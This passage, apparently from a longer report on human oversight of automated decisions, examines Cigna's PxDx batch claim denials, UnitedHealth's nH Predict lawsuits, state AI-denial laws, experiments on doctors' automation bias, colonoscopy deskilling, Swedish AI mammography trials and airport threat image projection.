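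Evidence of time and authority is harder to fake than a signature, which takes a second whether or not the recruiter has read anything. Hiring systems can record when somebody opened an application, and a recruiter who claimed to have reviewed 300 in an hour would have spent an average of 12 seconds on each. A recruiter could leave each one on screen for two minutes without reading it, but that would take ten hours, as long as reading them. Evidence of authority can include emails in which a manager accepts or reverses a recruiter's choice.

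Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate. Employers measured only speed, and bought software to increase it. Under Colorado's rules, a very fast review becomes evidence against the employer, which gives employers a reason to allow reviewers more time.

An employer can much more easily manufacture evidence that a decision went against the software, for example by occasionally hiring the third-ranked candidate instead of the first. Like any override, this wouldn't show that the choice was right.

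Time and authority don't prove good judgement either, because a recruiter can spend two minutes looking for reasons to agree with the ranking. To check whether the ranking misses good applicants, the employer could have a recruiter read 20 of the 280 unopened applications, chosen at random and with the ranks hidden. If two of them were as good as those in the top 20, about 28 of the 280 probably were, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. None of the rebuttal evidence that Staney lists requires an employer to estimate how many good applications went unopened.

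## Doctors' signatures on health insurance denials

American health insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary, meaning suited to the patient's condition. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, the doctors who signed these refusals had the training to judge a claim and the authority to approve it. But according to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one, too little time to use their training or authority.

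ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported this in 2023 after an investigation with The Capitol Forum. Regulators told ProPublica that the reviewing doctor should examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use medical expertise to decide. The rule concerns refusals, so software can usually approve a claim without a doctor. A wrong refusal can leave a patient with an unexpected bill or without treatment, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer some money.

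### How PxDx worked

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician Cigna had hired to find savings, built it with his team more than a decade before the investigation. They listed the tests and treatments Cigna would accept for each illness. A clinic's bill contains a code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and the software could approve the claim if the two matched Cigna's list. Otherwise, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

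Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Two others said the claims sent for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test in a letter signed by a medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

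The codes on a bill don't show why a doctor ordered a test, which is a good reason to have another doctor look at the file. But the second Cigna doctor cited the patient's records and still got it wrong, so more reading would not have prevented every mistake.

### Three thousand reviews an hour

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, the hourly rate was:

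3,600 seconds / 1.2 seconds = 3,000 reviews

All 300,000 would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials alone supports much the same conclusion. An internal spreadsheet credited one medical director with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days in those two months only on these claims, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each. Reviewing each claim for two minutes would have taken 12 or 13 full-time doctors. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

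Cigna's review times are much better evidence of ceremonial oversight than the Spanish police's agreement rate, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 or even 9.5 seconds. The times do not show how many denials were wrong. Muney said the system was only a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and he may have been right about many of the 300,000 claims.

### Why the doctors had no time

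Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it. Paying for a cheap test cost less than denying the claim. PxDx made denials cheaper by removing nearly all of the review.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It had been paying every claim for the test without looking at the file. A company presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by having a doctor properly review each of those claims before denying it.

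When few patients appeal, an insurer has little financial reason to find its own mistakes. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if Cigna had lost every appeal over the nerve test, it would have given back about $120,000 of the $2.4 million and paid to handle the appeals.

The medical directors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica reports no bonus or penalty tied to it, so the pressure may have been mild. But because the scorecard counted only cases handled, a doctor who stopped to read a file would have looked slower and received no credit for correcting a mistake.

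Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the doctors formally had causal power, since they could refuse to sign. They also had the medical knowledge, but didn't know the facts about the patient because they had no time to open the file. Better-qualified doctors would have had just as many claims to review, and a new right to overrule the software wouldn't have helped because the doctors already had one. Effective oversight would have required far fewer claims per doctor. Muney said that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient.

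### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they never prevented anyone from receiving care. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who has to pay for one test may decline later tests.

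Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed. Cigna said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial, and that they could work quickly because the policies already contained the relevant medical evidence. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether claims were medically necessary.

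Cigna has a point about the easy cases. If a policy covers a test for only three illnesses and the bill lists a fourth, a doctor who reads the codes has little left to decide. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and a company that believes this should ask lawmakers to drop the requirement. In harder cases, such as van Terheyden's, the right decision depends on facts that aren't in the codes.

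In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as letting an algorithm decide, in the court's words, "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny a request as medically unnecessary. The court reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

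At this stage the court had to take the patients' allegations as true, so it has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way. It dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, this was because the patients could not point to a plan term that required coverage. An insurer can therefore break a promise of medical review even when the denial is correct.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

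nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital, whereas PxDx checks a bill after treatment. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares the patient with about six million others in a database. The patients in the dispute had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people.

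Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes the lawsuit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

According to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average, 100 such patients could exceed their forecasts by a total of 20 days. Ten patients who each needed three extra days would use 30, and staff would have to send others home early to offset the additional ten.

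If this account is right, staff had a personal reason to agree with the software, which is worse than having no time to disagree. Longer reviews would not fix this, because an employee who reads the whole file and decides the patient should stay another week still has to explain the missed target. The target also prevents anyone from learning how good the forecasts are, because if staff end care on the day the software predicted, the prediction will look accurate in the records.

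UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that it uses nH Predict as a guide for planning care, not to make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealth Group (2026) denied nearly all the allegations but admitted that Lokken's coverage ended and that appeals followed. The company may well be right that a person made the final decision in every case, but a guide can largely determine that decision if the company disciplines employees for departing from it.

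### What a 90 percent reversal rate means

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. News reports often present the 90 percent figure as nH Predict's error rate.

The reversal rate on appeal is compatible with almost any error rate among all denials. If patients appealed 0.2 percent of denials and won 90 percent of those appeals, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 denials. If all of those were correct, 0.18 percent of all denials would be wrong, and if none were, 99.98 percent would be.

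Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 percent too high for everyone else. But a frail patient without relatives to help may not appeal, however strong the case is. An appeal can also bring in documents the insurer hadn't seen, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. The rate describes the insurer's denials rather than the tool's forecasts, which could be wrong more or less often.

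The 0.2 percent figure may not describe nH Predict. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed the same share of more than 49 million denials in 2021. The complaint against Cigna also uses the figure, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, although Cigna's own estimate was 5 percent.

Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. That is over 300,000 reversals, or at least 9.6 percent of all denials. These figures cover every insurer, whether or not it used software, so they don't show how much software contributed. They do show that insurers' first reviews let through many denials that were later overturned on appeal. An insurer could estimate how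 many unappealed denials would also be overturned by having independent doctors review a random sample of them.

### Where the lawsuits stand

By September 2026 neither court had decided whether the insurers did what the patients allege.

The court dismissed most of the claims in the UnitedHealth case in February 2025. The surviving claims concern the company's promises. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that UnitedHealth said in its plan materials that clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether it had kept its word. Claims that overlapped with federal Medicare standards failed, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

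In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported that the company had until 29 April because some of the records went back nearly nine years. In September a *Scheduling Order* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

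Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August. They proposed that the patients request class action status by 29 October, with written arguments on it continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Three of the six original plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never reviewed their bills. Patients often can't tell whether software denied their claim, which makes it hard to find the right plaintiffs.

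Both cases rely heavily on documents in which the insurer promised that a doctor or clinician would decide. An insurer could avoid similar lawsuits by removing that promise, unless the law also requires a human decision.

### What lawmakers did next

In May 2023 a House committee asked Cigna for documents about PxDx, ProPublica reported. A later Senate committee report found that claims-processing software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays, according to the benefits consultancy NFP. But the states passed most of the new rules.

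California already required a health professional to make these denials when Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches. Its SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025 and also requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must also take account of the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data. A forecast drawn only from six million other patients would not meet these requirements, nor would a denial based only on two codes.

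Other states followed with rules of varying detail. The federal government wrote a similar requirement into WISeR, a pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies in the pilot use AI and other tools to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance that had rarely required advance approval.

| Rule | What it requires of the human | What it lets someone check |
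|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Consider the treating doctor's advice and the patient's history and circumstances | Regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must review its results periodically |
| Texas, SB 815 | Make the denial, with no part of it left to an automated system | The insurance commissioner can audit the insurer's use of the software |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Make the denial, since software may not | Insurers must review the software's results at least every three months |
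| Arizona, HB 2175 | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement | No specific audit |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician makes each refusal | The Medicare agency audits the companies' decisions |

California's rule is the most specific about evidence, and Arizona's comes closest to forbidding batch signatures. Texas' wording may turn out to be the strictest, because a patient could argue that software that selects a claim for denial has already made part of the decision. WISeR mostly restates the requirement that a human decide, though its audits could reveal bad denials.

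None of them sets a minimum review time or limits how many denials a doctor may sign in an hour. A fixed minimum would be crude, since some claims are simple. But regulators could require insurers to record and report review times, and insurers would find it hard to justify 3,000 denials an hour. Colorado's hiring rules already treat a recruiter's review time as evidence.

The audits in the state laws also examine mainly the software, so an inspector could find that a program applies its coverage policy correctly and never learn that the doctors approve everything it proposes. And federal law generally stops states from regulating health plans in which an employer pays the claims itself.

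The state laws do little about incentives, and WISeR creates a new one. The government pays the screening companies a share of the money it saves when they prevent unnecessary care, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. A company may therefore earn money by refusing a request but not by approving it. The clinicians who must confirm each refusal work for these companies. Audits and the quality adjustments may discourage improper refusals, but a doctor on a fixed salary from Medicare would have less reason to agree with the software.

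## Experiments with doctors who check AI

Cigna's doctors had no time to read the files. In an experiment, researchers can give doctors enough time and no financial reason to agree with a machine. Researchers also know the right answer to every case, so they can count the errors the doctors miss. Doctors in recent experiments still missed many of the machine's errors, and when the machine was good, they sometimes made its results worse. A large trial of breast screening in Sweden instead used AI to choose which X-rays needed only one doctor rather than two, then counted the cancers that screening had missed.

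### A heart-sound program that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system begins to fail. It describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal (containing a murmur, for example). Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked and saw two visual displays of the sound.

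The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. In fact, the researchers had edited its answers to make it less reliable over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the displays also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

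With the AI's help, participants classified 81 percent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58 percent in the last. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants caught 58 percent of its errors there.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. The other 30 did not report one, although the AI had just given them ten wrong answers in a row.

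In the first block, when the AI was reliable, it would have made 10 errors per 100 recordings on its own, but the participants made almost 19. Even if they missed every one of the AI's errors, they must have rejected at least 9.5 percent of its correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight: the human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. The participants didn't meet the first definition in this block. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, so they met the first definition but not the second.

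### Answering before the AI does

The study also tested a common remedy for automation bias, which is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Half the participants classified each recording, rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. The researchers expected the first method to work better, but it didn't. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52 percent and the others scored 65 percent.

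Participants who answered first did not become significantly less accurate in their initial, unaided judgements, so some of them had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in those judgements also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led participants to question themselves instead of the AI.

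That would have been reasonable in any single case. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in about six of every seven disagreements. But the doctor should also expect to disagree with it on only about two recordings in ten, and in the last block would have disagreed on about eight. The number of disagreements was evidence of a malfunction, but it is easy to miss when thinking about one patient at a time.

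This is one experiment with 24 people in each group, so it doesn't prove that answering first is harmful. Answering first may help doctors keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, though it takes longer. The last block changed two things at once, so the effect of the wrong answers can't be separated from the effect of the mismatched displays. Only 11 participants were experienced physicians, and few were cardiologists. Experience made no measurable difference to the results, but a difference could go undetected in a group this small.

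Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many more results.

### Wrong advice in other specialties

Doctors trained to use AI were still susceptible to its mistakes in a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o model. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted it, and the group that received the errors did significantly worse. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

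Errors may be even harder to catch in fluent writing. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed replies that AI had drafted to patients' messages. On average, they missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical information service epocrates reports that the doctors submitted 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

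Wrong advice also made clinicians less accurate when diagnosing autism in children. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that they were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it suggested a wrong one.

Experience helps doctors resist automation bias, but how much it helps varies between experiments. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions, trainee radiologists who were further along in their training were far less prone to this bias. The study included only 20 trainees, who read descriptions of scans instead of the scans.

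The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience each rated 50 real mammograms (breast X-rays) using a standard set of categories. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 20 percent of the time, and very experienced ones 46 percent of the time.

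The radiologists also rejected many correct suggestions. Even the very experienced ones chose a wrong category for about 18 percent of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. At these rates, counting all errors equally, their review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 28 percent of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the AI would have to be wrong about half the time. A hospital would be unlikely to buy an AI that was wrong in even 28 percent of cases. Some of the radiologists' errors may have mattered little to patients, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same treatment.

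### Doctors who overrule a correct AI

Doctors who check AI also sometimes fail to act on correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 ultrasound recordings of the heart, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without the AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of their errors concerned a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and they kept making these errors after the AI had pointed to the right diagnosis. They did become faster and more consistent with the AI.

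Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better on average than people alone. They did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone mainly in tasks where people had to choose between fixed options, as most reviewers do.

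In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone scored 55 percent on the reviews. With the AI they scored 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

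If that is right, human review becomes less useful as the machine improves, unless the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't. AI has become much more capable since these experiments, so reviewers in many jobs have probably become less like the people identifying birds and more like the people reading hotel reviews.

### Whether feedback helps

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did no better on average when the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and offered a more hopeful explanation. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments that told participants the right answer after each case, so participants in the rest had almost no way to learn when the AI was reliable.

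Participants who received both explanations and feedback tended to do better with the AI than either did alone, while those who received explanations without feedback tended to do worse. An explanation may help only people who can find out whether earlier explanations were correct. But none of the experiments compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. The estimated benefit is also uncertain enough that it could be zero.

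Feedback also has to be easy to interpret. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified. The doctors didn't notice the errors even when the results contradicted the AI's classifications, and they did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. One patient's failure to recover is weak evidence about a classification, because patients fail to recover for many reasons. People learn more easily when they get a clear answer on each case, as airport screeners do when they miss a planted test image.

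### Why a clinic's catch rate may differ

These experiments give good reason not to assume that a qualified, willing reviewer will catch most of a machine's errors. In several of them, reviewers caught fewer than half. But a hospital can't assume that its own doctors would catch errors at the same rate as the reviewers in any one experiment.

In the heart-sound study, the AI was wrong on 20 of 40 recordings. A tool in routine use might be wrong on 2 of 40, or far fewer. Doctors in a clinic could therefore be less alert and catch a smaller share of its errors, especially at the end of a long shift. Doctors in an experiment also don't have to defend their decisions. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that a doctor who might have to justify overruling an AI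 could find it less risky to agree.

In other ways, a doctor in a clinic is better placed to catch the AI's mistakes than a participant in a study. The doctor can get information that the AI lacks by examining the patient, reading the history, ordering another test or asking a colleague. Classifying a heart sound is often only the first step in a diagnosis, so a later step could reveal an error. The doctor also knows that a mistake could kill somebody, whereas a participant in a study loses nothing by guessing.

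A laboratory session of an hour or two cannot show what happens to reviewers who use AI for months. To learn that, researchers have to study doctors at work.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by drawing a box around anything that looks like one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had begun to use such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

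Many people took this as evidence that using AI had made the doctors less skilled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave Science Media Centre several reasons for caution. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. New technology often brings other changes to a clinic, which the study did not measure. The drop also appeared within three months, and Osmani doubted that a doctor with over 27 years of experience could lose skill so fast. The doctors might have changed their habits instead.

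In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may move their attention elsewhere when a tool reliably does part of the job. Doctors might search each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. This shift becomes dangerous if the tool fails and nobody has kept up the old skill. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

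A Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

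| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. However, the result for experienced doctors is statistically compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

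The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it for some of their patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travel less across the image when AI is helping, which fits the idea that doctors learn a habit of waiting for the AI's box. They could still search thoroughly after a few weeks without it.

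Even a temporary habit of waiting for the AI to draw a box weakens oversight, because the doctor is then more likely to overlook anything the AI fails to mark. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off.

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make some of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10.

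AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the work is proportional to the number of readings, about 88 percent of the mammograms had only one reader.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Because these rates don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, the researchers also followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard-reading group.

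The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than with the standard method. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the final results, in which the rate was 12 percent lower, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The method passed, although the reduction could be due to chance. Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

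The trial counted the cancers that radiologists working with the AI missed, so it didn't need to measure how often a radiologist corrected the AI. This count is a much better basis for changing a rule than the assumption that two readers must be safer than one. If Swedish clinics had instead kept both radiologists but given the second one three seconds per mammogram, every mammogram would still have had two readers on paper, just as every Cigna denial had a doctor's signature. Nobody would have known how many more cancers the clinics were missing.

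MASAI doesn't justify removing the remaining radiologist. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, an AI and one radiologist detected 4 percent more cancers, and the AI alone detected 2 percent fewer, a difference small enough to meet the study's standard. But an AI that works well in a trial could later malfunction, and the heart-sound study gives little reason to expect the last radiologist to notice.

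MASAI's evidence also comes from one version of its AI, version 1.7. In a separate study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, that version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent. Both versions gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule a single radiologist would have read the mammograms of more than half of the women with these cancers. The newer version looks better, but a later update could be worse, and interval cancers can take two years to appear. A screening programme could get an earlier warning by checking every week whether the share of mammograms with the top score had suddenly changed, and by sending a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist.

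## Baggage screeners and airline pilots: rules that test and train the human

Aviation rules, unlike most of the rules described so far, make someone check how well the required person does the job. Airport screeners have to find fake weapons that software adds to the X-ray images of real bags, and US screeners can lose their jobs if they keep failing their annual tests. Airline pilots practise in simulators for failures they may never meet in flight. Even so, US auditors found that the authorities often didn't know how well screeners searched or how much pilots flew by hand.

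### Why people miss rare targets

Screeners look at image after image and almost never see a weapon. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and co-workers used an artificial baggage-screening task to test how this rarity affects a search. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

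*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation. A searcher has to decide how much evidence is enough to call something a target and how long to look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. These habits save time and seldom lead to a mistake. If 1 percent of images contain a weapon, someone who clears every bag is right 99 percent of the time.

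Experts have the same problem. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that specialists in reading mammograms missed 30 percent of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when researchers made cancers common. A test with many targets can therefore greatly overstate how well a reviewer performs at work.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments on ways to reduce missed targets. A second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, and forcing people to search for longer didn't help with difficult images. Making targets more common did help. In one experiment, people searched 1,000 baggage images, 2 percent of which contained a target. At intervals they also searched blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and were told whether their answers were right.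 They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

The blocks therefore increased both the catch rate and the rate of false overrides. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm leads to a few minutes of searching and a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft.

### How threat image projection works

Airports make weapons seem more common by planting pictures of them, a method called threat image projection. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) specifies how it must work:

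1. The screener logs in with a unique identifier, so the system can record who gave each response.
2. For a set percentage of bags, the software inserts the X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, into the image of the real bag. The position varies. If screeners can't see the bags themselves, the software may instead show a ready-made image of a whole bag with a threat inside.
3. The screener gets no warning and has to decide about the bag as usual.
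4. If the image was planted, a message tells the screener so, whether or not he or she spotted the threat. If the screener raises an alarm and the software had planted nothing, a message reports that too.
5. The system stores each screener's results for at least 12 months.

Screeners see no message when they correctly clear an ordinary bag. This probably helps. Caruso and colleagues cite research in which people became more reluctant to report a target when they constantly received confirmation that nothing was there.

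The EU regulation, as adopted, lets planted images count as a screener's regular training if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. Otherwise, the screener needs six hours of image training and testing every six months. Screeners must also renew their certificates at least every three years, which involves an image test and an evaluation of their work. Those who fail lose their authorisation unless they correct the shortcomings, normally within three months.

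In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires managers to review each officer's results monthly. Officers who find less than a secret target percentage of the planted images must take remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony for Congress's audit office, the GAO. An officer who misses a prohibited item in an operational test must stop doing that task until he or she completes retraining.

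The EU also normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of reviewing images at a time, followed by a break of at least ten minutes, according to *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA. In a simulation that CASRA describes, screeners had 12 seconds for each image, a rate of 100 bags in 20 minutes.

### Missing results and undercover tests

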